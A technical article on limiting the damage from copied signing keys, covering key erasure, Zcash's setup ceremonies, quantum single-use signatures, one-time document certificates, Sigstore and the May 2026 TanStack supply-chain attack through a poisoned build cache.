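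Programs normally release memory without clearing it. If the programmer adds an instruction to overwrite the key first, the compiler may remove that instruction because nothing reads the memory afterwards. The operating system may already have written the key to disk, either to free up memory or because the computer went into hibernation. A crash can put the key in an error report, which is how Microsoft at first thought its 2016 key had leaked. A snapshot of a virtual machine can include the full contents of its memory. Memory chips can also hold their contents for seconds after the machine is switched off, and for longer if someone cools them.

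Keys stored on disk are harder to erase. Solid-state drives spread their writes over many memory cells so that no cell wears out early. When a program overwrites a key with zeros, the drive usually puts the zeros in fresh cells and leaves the key in the old ones until it needs the space. The program then reads back zeros, but someone who removes the chips may still be able to recover the key. Backups can also keep copies of the key for years.

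The best defence is to avoid making these copies. A careful signing program creates the key in memory, tells the operating system not to move that memory to disk, signs the file, and overwrites the key with an instruction that the compiler isn't allowed to remove. If a secret has to be stored on a disk, its owner can encrypt it and later destroy the encryption key, which helps when that key is somewhere easier to erase, such as a hardware module.

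None of this stops a person who wants to keep a copy of the key. *Revocable Quantum Digital Signatures* (Morimae, Poremba and Yamakawa, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who lends her signing key to her colleague Bob while she is on leave. When she returns, Bob can delete the key in front of her, but she cannot tell whether he has already copied or sold it.

An outsider likewise can't tell from the signature on a release whether a software publisher erased the key right after signing or still has it. Many hardware modules can sign a statement that they created a key internally and don't allow anyone to export it, which is better evidence than the publisher's promise. However, the outsider then has to trust the manufacturer and the module's own long-lived key. Document binding makes a surviving copy of the signing key much less dangerous, because the certificate is valid for only one piece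 of content.

### The Zcash ceremonies

The creators of Zcash, a cryptocurrency launched in 2016, had to convince strangers that a secret no longer existed. Zcash lets people hide the amounts of their payments and uses a cryptographic proof to show that the payments create no new money. The proof system needed a set of public numbers calculated from a random secret. Anyone who knew the secret could counterfeit coins, and because the amounts were hidden, others might never notice.

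Six people in different places generated the numbers together in October 2016. In simplified form, they started with a public point G on a curve. The first participant chose a secret number s₁, calculated s₁G and passed on the result. The second multiplied this by another secret number, and so on, until the group had

P = s₁ × s₂ × s₃ × s₄ × s₅ × s₆ × G

Each participant then destroyed their own number. Somebody who obtained five of the six still couldn't calculate the full secret without the last factor. Users therefore only had to trust that at least one participant had been honest and had erased their number completely.

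Some of the participants physically destroyed their computers. One took part under the name John Dobbertin and turned out in 2022 to be Edward Snowden, the former US intelligence contractor. A user who distrusted him or anyone else in the group could still rely on the result if at least one other participant had done the job properly. For a second set of numbers, completed in 2018, Zcash used dozens of participants, so an attacker would have had to compromise far more people.

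The first ceremony nevertheless had a serious flaw unrelated to erasure. In 2018 Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer working on Zcash, discovered that the participants had followed a faulty published method and calculated extra numbers that should have stayed secret. These numbers were in the ceremony's public record and would have let an attacker counterfeit coins without any of the six secrets. Zcash fixed the flaw that October and found no sign that anyone had used it.

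A software publisher could share out a single-use signing key in a similar way. Several people or machines would each create a part of the key, and all of them would be needed to sign, but they would never combine the parts. After the release, the key would be destroyed as soon as one of them erased their part. This protects against a careless or dishonest colleague, but the group could still sign a malicious file that all of its members believe to be genuine.

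### Keys that physics allows only once

A quantum signing key could remove the need to trust that its owner erased it. Unlike ordinary data, an unknown quantum state cannot be copied perfectly, and measuring it generally changes it. Cryptographers have used these properties to design signing keys that stop working after one signature.

Morimae and colleagues describe a simple version for a one-bit message, which resembles a single pair in Lamport's scheme. The issuer chooses two random values, x₀ and x₁, and publishes a one-way function of each. The issuer then gives the signer a quantum state that combines the two values, rather than the values themselves. The signer signs by measuring this state in one of two ways. One produces either x₀ or x₁, which serves as the signature for "0", and the other produces a string of bits that depends on both values, which serves as the signature for "1".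 Either measurement uses up the state, so the signer can sign only one of the two messages.

A cheat could sign "0" and then guess a valid answer for "1" with a 50% chance of success, so the full design repeats the procedure until that chance is negligible. Only the issuer can check a signature for "1", because the check requires the original secret values. The issuer in this version must therefore still protect those values.

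One-shot signatures go further, because even the signer can't produce valid signatures for two different messages. The signer creates both the quantum signing key and an ordinary public key, without an issuer. A publisher that signed a release with such a key would not have to prove that it had erased anything, because the signature itself would be evidence that the key was used up. If the publisher cancelled the release, it could sign a meaningless message instead to provide the same evidence.

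Morimae and colleagues also designed a quantum key that can sign many messages before its user destroys it. The user destroys the key by measuring it, which produces a certificate of deletion in ordinary data that Alice could check when she returns from leave. The key and its signatures grow with every message because each signature has to include the whole chain of earlier ones.

Nobody has a practical device for any of this. The signer would need to keep a large and fragile quantum state intact from creating the key until signing. Even with such a device, a thief could try to steal the login the publisher uses to obtain certificates.

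## One-time certificates for signed documents

A certificate authority can make a copied signing key nearly useless by issuing a certificate that is valid for only one document. This requires no quantum hardware. Researchers in Brazil proposed such one-time certificates in 2022. In November 2025, two people who co-wrote the internet's main certificate standard brought a similar design to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. In both designs, the signer uses an ordinary key once and then destroys it. The certificate contains a hash of the document and never expires. The designs differ in what happens if a copy of the key survives.

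### Small files, lay signers and long disputes

A software company can train the few people who sign its releases, but in a country with digital signatures, millions of people may sign leases, loans and medical forms, most of them without knowing what a signing key is. Each signed document may have to serve as evidence for decades, and the person who signed it may later want to deny having done so.

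Maniatis, Giuli and Baker (2001), in *Enabling the Long-Term Archival of Signed Documents through Time Stamping*, describe two kinds of dispute. A borrower who regrets a loan can falsely claim that a thief had the key and forged the signature. Someone whose key really was stolen may be unable to disown a forged signature, because it looks exactly like a genuine one. Even a timestamp can't distinguish the owner's signatures from the thief's if they were made after the theft but before the owner reported it.

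Keeping a key safe is also harder for lay signers. Many keep their key on a smartcard or USB token, which may work only with certain card readers or operating systems. An owner who loses or breaks one has to tell the CA so that it can revoke the certificate. A cloud service can store the key instead, but then the signer can't be sure that nobody else has used it. In *One-Time Certificates for Reliable and Secure Document Signing*, Mayr, Zambonin and colleagues (2022) conclude that a signature system must either restrict who may take part or stop asking people to look after keys, and they chose to remove the stored key.

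### From the document's hash to the deleted key

Signing a lease with a one-time certificate works like this:

1. The tenant logs in with a login provider, which returns an identity token, and the signing program creates an ordinary key pair.
2. The program hashes the lease and sends the hash, the public key and the identity token to the CA.
3. The CA checks the token and issues a certificate containing the tenant's name, the public key and the hash.
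4. The program attaches the certificate to the lease, hashes the two together and signs the result.
5. The program deletes the signing key. The landlord receives the lease, the certificate and the signature.

The landlord's software checks the signature and the chain of certificates as usual. It then hashes the original lease and compares the result with the hash in the certificate.

Suppose a thief uses malware to copy the key before the program deletes it. The thief can write a lease with double the rent and sign it, and the signature will match the public key. But the certificate contains the original lease's hash, so the software rejects the forgery. To get a certificate for the altered lease, the thief would have to log in as the tenant.

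The CA never needs to see the document, but the hash can still reveal which document is being signed. A CA could hash a public petition in advance and refuse a certificate to anyone who tries to sign it. If a form has only a few possible answers, the CA could hash every version to find out which one the signer chose. Mayr and colleagues suggest adding a random value to the document before hashing it, so that the CA can't recognise the hash. The signer includes this value with the signature so that recipients can recompute the hash.

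Silvano, Mayr and colleagues (2026), in *Redefining Digital Web Signature Secrecy*, built a version that runs in the signer's web browser. The document and the key both stay on the user's computer, whereas many signing websites require users to upload the document, and some also hold the key. Signing a document of up to 5 megabytes takes about a second, and verifying it takes 0.15 seconds. Users still have to trust the website to some extent, because a browser normally downloads the signing program from the site, and a dishonest site could supply one that copies the document.

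### Why the certificate can last forever

CAs revoke ordinary certificates mainly because someone may have stolen the key or because the details in the certificate are out of date, for instance because the holder has changed jobs. A one-time certificate largely removes both reasons. A stolen key can't sign a different document, and the CA checks the signer's details just before the signature. If the signer later changes jobs, the certificate still correctly shows the job they had when they signed.

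Mayr and colleagues therefore set the expiry date far beyond the useful life of any document and do without revocation for signers' certificates. Existing software still checks for a revocation list, so the CA publishes a single empty one that is valid for as long as the CA's own certificate.

The certificate's issue date also takes the place of a timestamp. The signature covers the certificate, so the signer can't have signed before the CA issued it.

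A permanent certificate suits a lease because the signature records a past event. It would be less suitable for a signed AI model that the company may have to recall, because the company would need another way to warn users.

### What the proofs assume

Mayr and colleagues give proofs that the signer's details can't be out of date, that the scheme is forward-secure, and that nobody can forge the signatures.

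The proof shows only that the signer's details were correct when the CA issued the certificate. Suppose a finance director obtains a certificate for a contract on Friday, leaves the company over the weekend and signs on Tuesday. The signature verifies, and the certificate still describes the signer as finance director. In the paper, signers are expected to sign immediately but aren't required to, and the recipient can't detect the delay without a separate timestamp.

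To prove forward security, the paper considers an attacker who can request signatures on any number of documents and then obtains the signing key. The attacker succeeds by producing a different document that verifies with one of the existing certificates. This is impossible if every certificate contains the hash of its document and recipients check that hash. The argument doesn't depend on when the attacker signs, so it also rules out forgeries dated after the theft, which forward security alone would allow. This leads directly to the claim that nobody can forge the signatures.

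That claim depends on an honest CA, a secure hash function and recipient software that compares the hashes. If an attacker could create two leases with the same hash, they could give the tenant the cheap one to sign and use a leaked key to sign the expensive one under the same certificate. The hash function has to resist such collisions for as long as the lease matters. Mayr and colleagues recommend a hash function at least as strong as the one used for the signature.

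Even when all these assumptions hold, a leaked key can do harm in one situation. If the tenant obtains the certificate but then decides not to sign the lease, a thief with the key can complete the signature, and the landlord's software would accept it because the hash matches. The signing program should delete the key as soon as the tenant cancels, but that won't help if the thief already has a copy, and the CA cannot withdraw the certificate.

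### How much depends on the certificate authority

The scheme's security depends little on the tenant's signature. Mayr and colleagues point out that signed documents would remain safe even if somebody broke the signer's signature algorithm, as long as the CA's algorithm and key stayed secure. An attacker could sign any lease in the tenant's name but would have no certificate for it.

For the same reason, the paper allows programs to create keys on ordinary computers and store them until someone needs to sign. It even permits using the same key for several documents, since each certificate still covers only one document. Deleting the key is a sensible precaution, but nearly all the protection comes from binding each certificate to its document.

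The binding also makes Lamport keys safer to use. To request a certificate, a signer normally has to sign the request with the new key to prove possession of it, so the signature on the document is the key's second. A second signature with a Lamport key reveals more of its secret values, but a forger who managed to sign another document with them would still need a certificate for that document.

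In a dispute, the CA's signature over the tenant's name, the hash and the date is therefore the most important evidence. It indicates that someone logged in as the tenant and asked to sign this exact lease. The tenant's signature shows that the signing program then completed the process, and it keeps the document compatible with existing signature standards.

A dishonest or hacked CA can create this evidence for any person and any document. Mayr and colleagues acknowledge this but treat it as out of scope. Conventional CAs can issue false certificates too, but the victim may be able to show that they have used a smartcard with a different public key for years. One-time certificates normally contain a new public key each time, so a false one doesn't stand out.

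A thief who steals the tenant's login can also obtain genuine certificates for documents the tenant has never seen. Mayr and colleagues consider the login an improvement on smartcards, which people sometimes lend to coworkers. The signer must log in again for each document, and the provider can require several forms of proof. But if a thief gets in, the CA can't revoke the resulting certificates the way Microsoft revoked those it had issued to Fox Tempest. The victim would have to warn recipients some other way. As future work, Mayr and colleagues suggest a monitoring system, similar to the public logs of website certificates, that could help people discover documents signed in their name.

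The CA uses its own key much more often than under the conventional system, because it has to sign a certificate for every document. Like Microsoft's key for login tokens, the CA's key can't be single-use. Mayr and colleagues compare the load with that of cloud signing services, which already use a customer's key for each signature.

### The cost in speed

Creating a new key for every document takes extra time, but the amount depends heavily on the algorithm. Mayr and colleagues timed five common ones on a desktop computer. The table gives the averages in microseconds (millionths of a second):

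| Algorithm | Create a key pair | Sign | Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-256 | 21 | 17 | 49 |
| Ed25519 | 35 | 31 | 84 |
| Ed448 | 176 | 174 | 194 |
| P-384 | 613 | 637 | 531 |
| RSA-3072 | 122,865 | 1,448 | 30 |

Generating an RSA key is slow because the computer has to search for two large prime numbers. It still takes only about an eighth of a second, which a person signing a lease would hardly notice, but the delays would add up on a server that signs for thousands of people.

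From these timings, the paper calculates that one machine creating each key on demand could sign 2.68 documents per second with RSA-3072 and about 5,074 with Ed25519. These rates appear too low because they correspond to creating three keys per document. By the paper's own count, each document needs one new key and three signatures (on the certificate request, the certificate and the document). Creating one key per document would give about 7.9 documents per second with RSA-3072 and 7,900 with Ed25519.

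Servers can avoid most of the delay by preparing keys and certificate requests in advance. The paper's estimate then rises to 345 documents per second with RSA-3072 and 16,242 with Ed25519, the same as for conventional signatures with one timestamp. These estimates exclude logging in and sending data over a network, which would probably take much longer than the cryptography.

One-time certificates slightly reduce the recipient's work. With a chain of four certificates, a basic conventional document requires eight signature checks: one for the document, four for the certificates and three for the revocation lists. A one-time certificate removes the check of the signer's revocation list, so one machine can verify about 1,698 documents per second with Ed25519, compared with 1,486 for the basic conventional format.

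The difference is greater for documents with timestamps. One timestamp raises the conventional total to 16 checks, and the European archive format, which has two, requires 24. But archives can use later timestamps to protect old documents before their algorithms become weak. An archive that keeps one-time certificates for 50 years might need to add timestamps too, which would reduce the advantage.

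### The IETF draft

The design proposed at the IETF grew out of server-based signing services that already create and destroy a key for each signature so they don't have to store users' keys. *One Signature Certificates* (Santesson and Housley, 2026) proposes binding each certificate to the signed document and removing the certificate's expiry date.

An IETF working group had adopted the proposal by March 2026, according to the IETF (2026) minutes. Version 02 came out on 1 July. Later that month, Santesson and Housley reported that they had no open issues and asked whether the draft was ready for the group's final review. They had also agreed to a few technical changes for the next version.

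The draft recommends an expiry date in the last second of the year 9999. It also recommends a marker that tells software to skip the revocation check, as defined in the IETF's *No Revocation Available for X.509 Public Key Certificates*. An earlier version required both. Because they are now optional, software has to check for each one separately and can't infer either from the document binding.

Mayr and colleagues hash the document before the certificate exists. In the IETF draft, the CA instead puts a hash of the exact data that the service will sign in the certificate. Some document formats include a hash of the certificate in that data, so neither the data nor the certificate can be completed first. For these formats, the draft specifies which parts of the data to leave out of the certificate's hash.

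### When a copy of the key survives

The two designs differ in whether recipients' software must check the binding. A CA can mark an additional field in a certificate as critical. Software must reject a certificate if it doesn't recognise a critical field, but it can ignore an unfamiliar field that isn't critical. Mayr and colleagues make the binding critical and require software to compare the hashes. Santesson and Housley recommend a non-critical binding. In their design, software should compare the hashes but can accept a signature without doing so.

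Suppose a fault in a signing service leaves a copy of the tenant's key on a disk, and a thief uses it to sign a lease with double the rent. The result depends on the landlord's software:

| Landlord's software | Critical binding | Non-critical binding |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't recognise the binding | Rejects both the genuine lease and the forgery | Accepts both |
| Recognises it and compares the hashes | Rejects the forgery | Rejects the forgery |
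| Recognises it but skips the comparison | Not allowed | Accepts the forgery |

If the software doesn't compare the hashes, someone who steals the key can use it indefinitely, because the certificate never expires and the CA can't revoke it. The thief can also backdate documents, because recipients take the certificate's issue date as the date of signing. A lease forged in 2035 could appear to date from 2026.

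With such software, the tenant's safety depends on the service having destroyed every copy of the key. By including the binding in the certificate, the CA asserts that the key is for this document only and that the service destroys it after signing. But the CA issues the certificate before the service signs, so it is vouching for the key's destruction before it happens. Santesson and Housley recommend that the CA's published policy explain how it makes sure of this. The recipient can't check whether anyone followed that policy.

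Participants argued about whether the binding should be critical when Santesson presented the idea in November 2025. According to the IETF (2025) minutes, Dennis Jackson and another participant insisted that it should. They argued that software that doesn't recognise a non-critical binding would treat the certificate as reusable forever, and nobody would notice the misuse. Santesson replied that a critical binding would force everyone to update their verification software, which would make the proposal impractical. A non-critical binding would still give the victim of a forgery clear grounds to deny the signature.

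The paper's stricter approach does have the drawback that Santesson described. Existing software that follows the rules would reject every document signed with the scheme until the software's developer added support for the binding. Mayr and colleagues still call the scheme backward-compatible because it uses the standard certificate format.

Santesson's answer works reasonably well for disputes between people. A tenant who sees the forged lease can have an expert hash it, and the mismatch will show that the CA issued the certificate for a different document. His answer works less well when a computer acts on a signature immediately, for example by paying an invoice or installing a program. Tim Hollebeek and other participants supported the proposal partly because it could be useful for signing software, where denying a forged signature afterwards wouldn't undo the damage.

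### Services with almost no revocations

Santesson and Housley also report that services that create a new key for each signature have operated for many years and produced millions of signatures with practically no revocations. Santesson told the IETF that Sweden had used this method for 15 years. The Swedish certificates still expire, and the problems this causes for archived documents were the main reason for the new proposal.

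This record suggests that stolen user keys haven't caused frequent, visible problems. It is weaker evidence that the services always destroy their keys, because a copied key could go unnoticed, and a user who believes the key no longer exists has little reason to ask for revocation. Revocation would also achieve little in most cases because, as Santesson and Housley explain, revoking a certificate after signing doesn't invalidate the signature under the usual European rules.

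The number of revocations is also a poor measure of harm from stolen logins. If a criminal logs in as somebody else and signs a loan, the victim will still have to dispute it, even if the service destroys the key as promised. The draft gives no figures for such cases.

### After the certificate authority closes

A certificate that lasts until 9999 is useful only while recipients can still trust the CA's public key. Maniatis and colleagues noted in 2001 that CAs come and go, so someone checking an old contract needs reliable evidence of which public key a CA used at the time. They proposed a network of independent computers that would regularly agree on a dated record of public keys. In simulations, 148 computers could do this every couple of days, even when an attacker controlled as many of them as the design could tolerate.

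Santesson and Housley assume that somebody will verify the document at least once before the CA's own certificate expires. After that, an archive could add the old CA to its list of trusted authorities, or another trusted authority could vouch for it. The CA could also renew its certificate. Santesson and Housley don't specify how recipients should decide whether to keep trusting an old CA.

A surviving copy of the CA's signing key would be far more dangerous than a tenant's. Someone who found it in 2050 could issue a certificate dated 2026 for any person and any document. The hash would match, and the recipient would have no independent timestamp to check the date against.

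The CA could reduce this risk by replacing its signing key every year and destroying the old one, which would give it a form of forward security. A conventional CA needs its key, or a substitute it has authorised, to keep publishing revocation lists for certificates it has already issued. A CA that issues only one-time certificates can sign its single empty revocation list at the start, and under the IETF draft it doesn't need a list at all. It therefore has no further use for a year's signing key after issuing that year's last certificate.

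## Sigstore and single-use keys for software releases

Sigstore, a free signing service used mainly for open-source software, also creates a new key for each signature and then discards it. A Sigstore certificate lasts only about ten minutes and, unlike a one-time certificate, doesn't contain a hash of the signed file. A public log records when the signer used the certificate. Discarding the publisher's signing key removes it as a target for thieves, but the publisher's login and several long-lived keys at Sigstore still need protection.

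### From login to discarded key

Suppose the maintainer of a Python library wants to sign version 2.4. According to Sigstore's *Overview* and Sigstore's *Threat Model*, it works like this:

1. The maintainer logs in with a provider such as Google or GitHub, which returns an identity token. This is a short statement, signed by the provider, that names the account and is addressed to Sigstore.
2. Cosign, Sigstore's signing program, creates an ordinary key pair in the computer's memory. It never writes the signing key to disk or sends it to Sigstore.
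3. Cosign sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
4. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that links the account to the public key for about ten minutes. It also enters the certificate in a public certificate log.
5. Cosign signs the library and sends its hash, the signature and the certificate to Rekor, a second public log. Rekor returns a signed receipt showing the time.
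6. Cosign discards the signing key, and the maintainer publishes the library with the signature, certificate and receipt.

An automated build workflow can do all this without a person logging in. GitHub gives the workflow a token, and the certificate then names the repository, the workflow file and the branch or tag the workflow ran from.

### How a logged time replaces revocation

A user who downloads version 2.4 has to know which identity should have signed it. Anyone with a Google account can get a valid Fulcio certificate, so a valid signature from an unknown account proves very little.

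The user's software checks that the certificate names the expected identity, that Fulcio signed it and that it appears in the certificate log. It then checks the signature against the file and confirms that Rekor recorded the signature while the certificate was valid. Rekor also supplies a proof that its log contains the entry. Because the log is a Merkle tree, the proof for one entry among a billion needs about 30 hashes.

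Most users download the library after the certificate has expired, but the library's signature still verifies, as a conventional timestamped signature would. If a thief finds a copy of the key an hour later, they can still compute a signature that matches the public key, but Rekor will record it with a time after the certificate expired, so it will fail verification. Sigstore's *Security model* gives this as the reason Fulcio doesn't need to revoke certificates.

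The protection fails if the user's software doesn't compare the times. Version 2.0.0 of Sigstore's Java library left out this check, and a faulty test missed the mistake. According to *CVE-2026-48791* in OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, an attacker who had copied a temporary key could have reused it later with the old certificate. Version 2.1.0 restored the check.

A publisher may still need to withdraw a properly signed release, for example because it contains a serious bug. Sigstore's developers recommend revoking the file instead of the key. Users would add the file to a list of releases that their software refuses to install, but somebody has to maintain and distribute the list.

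### A key stolen within ten minutes

If malware copies the maintainer's key during signing, an attacker can sign anything with it until the certificate expires. The certificate names the maintainer but not the library, so users' software will accept a malicious file signed with the stolen key. A one-time certificate containing the library's hash would prevent this, provided that users' software compared it with the downloaded file's hash.

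The thief has to enter the forged signature in Rekor, or users' software will reject it. The entry is public and shows the maintainer's identity, so the maintainer can discover the forgery, though possibly only after people have installed the file.

Neither a Sigstore certificate nor a one-time certificate protects against theft of the identity token, which played a part in the attack on TanStack's packages in May 2026.

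### The secrets that remain

Sigstore's threat model considers what an attacker could do by taking over each part of the system. In most cases, stealing the key that the part uses would be enough:

| Secret | Who keeps it | What a thief could do | How to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login to the signer's account | The signer | Sign anything that account is trusted to sign | The login provider may be able to restore the account |
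| Key for identity tokens | The login provider | Sign as any of the provider's users | Depends on the provider |
| Fulcio's CA key | Sigstore | Sign as anyone | Holders of the root keys withdraw trust in it |
| Certificate log key | Sigstore | Hide certificates or show different users different records | Holders of the root keys replace it |
| Rekor's key | Sigstore | Give signatures false times or deny that genuine ones exist | Holders of the root keys replace it, but the log's history may be hard to repair |
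| Enough of the root keys | Several people at different organisations | Replace all of Sigstore's other keys and sign as anyone | Sigstore can't recover unless it regains control of the root keys |

An attacker with a stolen account, a login provider's key or Fulcio's key can obtain a certificate that looks genuine. The logs don't prevent this, but the certificate has to appear in the public log, so the real owner of the identity can notice it afterwards. Fulcio doesn't look for suspicious certificates itself.

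A thief who has only Rekor's key can't sign a release as the maintainer. But if the thief also has a copy of an old signing key, they can sign a new file and use Rekor's key to give it a false time within the old certificate's ten-minute validity period. Erasing the signing key therefore still matters after the certificate expires.

Sigstore's security ultimately depends on its root keys, which are used to approve changes to its other keys. In the documentation's example, five people each keep one root key offline, and any three of them can approve a change. A thief with only one or two keys therefore can't approve changes, and the group can lose two keys and still replace them.

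If somebody steals Fulcio's key, three of the root holders sign a new list of trusted keys that marks the stolen key as compromised from a certain date. Users' software downloads the list through The Update Framework (TUF), a system for distributing software and keys securely, and can detect an attacker who keeps sending it an old list. Releases signed before the theft still verify, whereas OpenAI's older macOS apps did not after OpenAI revoked their certificate.

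### Can Sigstore do without its own certificate authority?

Fulcio's key is an attractive target for attackers. The login provider could remove the need for it by vouching for the public key directly. In a preprint, Yan-Cheng Chang proposed placing the public key inside the identity token and publishing the token with the software.

Sigstore's developers replied that many providers don't let users add such data to a token. Providers also replace the keys that sign their tokens and may stop publishing the old public keys, and then nobody could check old releases. Somebody could archive those public keys, but users would have to trust the archive. Tokens can also contain private information, such as whether an account uses two-factor authentication, which would help attackers find weakly protected accounts.

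The proposal would also have replaced Rekor with a timestamp authority. This can work, but users would have to trust the timestamp authority's key, and maintainers would lose the public record of signatures made in their name.

### Watching for misuse

A public log helps only if somebody checks it. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes the security company's work on rekor-monitor, a program that alerts maintainers when an unexpected log entry uses their identity and checks that nobody has altered existing entries. Maintainers can run it on GitHub, but in December 2025 a hosted alert service was only a suggestion.

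Watching the log can be impractical for a maintainer. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes this problem for AICR, a project whose build workflow signs its releases. Rekor's original search function couldn't look up a workflow's identity, and the project had no fixed public key to search for. It would have had to read every entry from every Sigstore user, and in its tests the log grew about 50 times faster than the project could read it.

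Rekor v2, a redesigned log that Sigstore released in 2025, largely fixes this. It publishes entries in files that a monitor can download in batches of 256, and it starts a new log each year. NVIDIA found that reading these batches was about a hundred times faster, so a single program could keep up.

Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* explains that signing takes a few seconds longer with Rekor v2 because the log processes requests in batches. It also doesn't issue signed timestamps, so signers need a separate timestamp authority, which adds another key to protect. But Rekor v2's design makes it easier for independent witnesses to confirm that Sigstore never changes or removes old entries.

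Sigstore first planned to move users to its new log, Rekor v2, within months, but later decided to keep the original as the default. Rekor v2 would break some existing software, and the planned move to quantum-resistant signatures will cause further disruption. The original log was still the default in July 2026, so a project like AICR had to choose Rekor v2 explicitly.

### Many signatures, few useful checks

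Homebrew, a package manager popular on Macs, adopted Sigstore-signed provenance statements in May 2024, according to Sigstore. PyPI, the main repository of Python packages, followed in November 2024, and Maven Central, its Java counterpart, followed in January 2025. NVIDIA began using Sigstore to sign models in its NGC catalogue in July 2025.

PyPI (2025) reports that 17% of the files uploaded that year came with such a signed statement. More than 50,000 projects used trusted publishing, which lets a build workflow upload packages with a short-lived identity token instead of a stored password. Sigstore says that projects using trusted publishing with PyPI's standard GitHub workflow sign by default, so their maintainers don't have to learn a new tool.

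Adoption looks much lower across all packages, because many are old or rarely updated. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) found signed statements for the latest version of only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages in each of four repositories. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) looked at more active packages, those with at least four releases since April 2024. Of these, 43% on npm, the main JavaScript repository, and 40% on PyPI had at least one release signed with a temporary key. On Maven Central, only about 0.1% of releases were signed this way. Maven requires a conventional signature on every file, so its publishers still have to look after long-lived keys.

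Users' software also has to decide which signer to expect. Santos-Grueiro tested a simple rule that raises an alert whenever a package's signing identity changes. It raised alerts for 75.8% of packages with at least two releases signed this way, largely because the certificates include the branch or tag. A workflow that runs from the tag "v2.4" and later from "v2.5" appears to change identity. Software can ignore the branch or tag, but it then also accepts a release from an unexpected branch.

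An attacker who steals a maintainer's npm account can also upload a package without any Sigstore signature. The malicious Axios releases that reached OpenAI's signing workflow in March 2026 came from a stolen maintainer account. Since November 2025, the package manager pnpm has offered a setting that blocks a release if its evidence of origin is weaker than that of an earlier release of the same package.

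This rule works only if an earlier release had such evidence, which was true of 17.5% of the attacked npm packages that Santos-Grueiro examined. In a reconstruction of known attacks, the rule flagged 17 malicious releases, but the attackers had enough access to add the missing evidence to 15 of them. The rule also blocked 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages. In 14 cases the cause was a single security fix that a maintainer had published by hand.

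### What users find difficult

For *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025), Kalu, Chen and colleagues interviewed 17 security practitioners from 13 companies, most of which used Sigstore. Eight participants praised how easy it was to use. Four liked signing with an existing account, and three mentioned the short-lived keys and certificates as an advantage.

Six participants had difficulties with the public log, and five of them cited privacy. A partly different group of six criticised the documentation. Some large companies also reached the public service's limit on signatures.

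The participants said very little about monitoring the logs, which is worrying because Sigstore depends on monitoring to detect stolen accounts, though they may just not have thought to mention it. The sample was probably biased towards Sigstore, because the researchers recruited through personal contacts and some participants worked at companies whose staff had helped create it. A follow-up survey produced only seven usable responses.

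A larger study, *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability* (Kalu, Tran and colleagues, 2026), examined problems that users had reported publicly. It used about 3,900 GitHub discussions from November 2021 to November 2025, covering Sigstore and four other systems that link signatures to a login or managed identity. The researchers classified 180 discussions by hand and used GPT-5.1 to apply their categories to the rest. They found usability problems in 2,965 discussions, or 76%.

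Difficulties with setup, login and integration made up 28% of the problems, missing features 27%, confusing instructions or error messages 26%, and unreliable behaviour 19%. One user couldn't log in because their computer's clock was three minutes off. Another pointed out that Cosign's instructions for checking a signature omitted the options that specify the expected identity and login provider.

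The researchers conclude that these systems move the difficulty from looking after keys to configuring identities and deciding which ones to trust. The examples support this, but the study had no comparison group of tools with conventional keys, so it can't show whether signing became easier overall. Also, almost half of the discussions concerned Vault, a program for managing passwords and other secrets that does much more than sign software.

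Reports about Sigstore's three main components fell by about 4% to 5% a month. For Cosign, this trend implies a drop of about 84% over four years. Its developers may have fixed the most common problems, but users may also have become less likely to report problems.

### Keeping an unreleased model out of the log

A company that signs an unreleased model through the public service doesn't reveal the weights, because Rekor stores only a hash of them. But the certificate shows who signed something and when. If a build workflow signed the model, the certificate also names the repository and the branch or tag, which might include the model's name. A competitor could watch for these entries to guess when a release is coming.

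The company can't delete the entry later. Anyone who obtains the model can hash the file and look up when the company signed it. OpenSSF's *Announcing the Sigstore Transparency Log Research Dataset* describes a public copy of the log that makes large searches much easier. (OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, is the industry group that backs Sigstore.)

Developers can keep a model's hash out of the public log by using a timestamp authority instead of Rekor, as Sigstore suggests for some proprietary files. However, Sigstore's public Fulcio service still publishes every certificate it issues, so the signer's identity and the approximate signing time remain visible.

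To hide those too, the company has to run a private instance of Sigstore with its own Fulcio and logs. A private instance also avoids the public service's signing limits and outages. Sigstore aims to keep the public Rekor log available 99.5% of the time, which allows nearly 44 hours of downtime a year.

The company then has to keep the keys for its CA, its logs and its root of trust. The build servers still don't need to store signing keys, and the CA key can stay in a hardware security module. But anyone who can use the CA key can issue a certificate for any employee or workflow in the company. Outside researchers can't see the private log, so the company has to monitor it, preferably with staff who don't run the CA.

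Private instances are also hard to set up. In the 2025 interviews, Kalu and colleagues found only two participants who used local or customised versions, and others complained about poor documentation and the cost of the servers. Customers outside the company would need a trustworthy way to obtain its root keys. If the company later publishes a model, it can avoid this problem by signing the weights again through the public service on release day.

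## Malicious TanStack packages with valid signatures

On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in about six minutes, all with valid signatures. TanStack, a family of open-source libraries for building websites, signed its releases through Sigstore with single-use keys. The attacker ran code inside the job that was allowed to request signatures, without stealing a signing key or a stored password.

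TanStack had taken the usual precautions. According to the security company Endor Labs, the project had two-factor login for every maintainer, signed provenance statements on every release, and trusted publishing instead of long-lived upload credentials. One of the affected packages gets 12.7 million downloads a week, according to VentureBeat.

The malware searched each computer that installed it for logins to cloud services, GitHub and npm, and used them to infect other packages that the victim maintained. Within 48 hours it had reached 172 packages on npm and PyPI. *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026) lists three npm packages and one Python package from the French AI developer Mistral AI among them. The attack also infected the two OpenAI computers whose compromise led the company to replace its signing certificates. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply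 chain ransom incident* (2026) describes another breach that followed, which was limited to Grafana's GitHub environment.

### How untrusted code reached the release job

The attack began with a pull request, a proposed change that anyone can submit to an open-source project. TanStack's *Postmortem* explains that one of the project's workflows automatically built the proposed code to measure its effect on file sizes. The workflow's author had tried to restrict this job because it ran code from strangers, but the job could still write to a cache of downloaded components that the release workflow also used.

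At 11:29 UTC the job saved a cache containing the attacker's code. Two minutes later the attacker emptied the pull request and closed it, so nothing suspicious was visible. The cache stayed in place for nearly eight hours, until a maintainer accepted an unrelated bug fix and the release workflow started. The workflow loaded the cache and ran the attacker's code.

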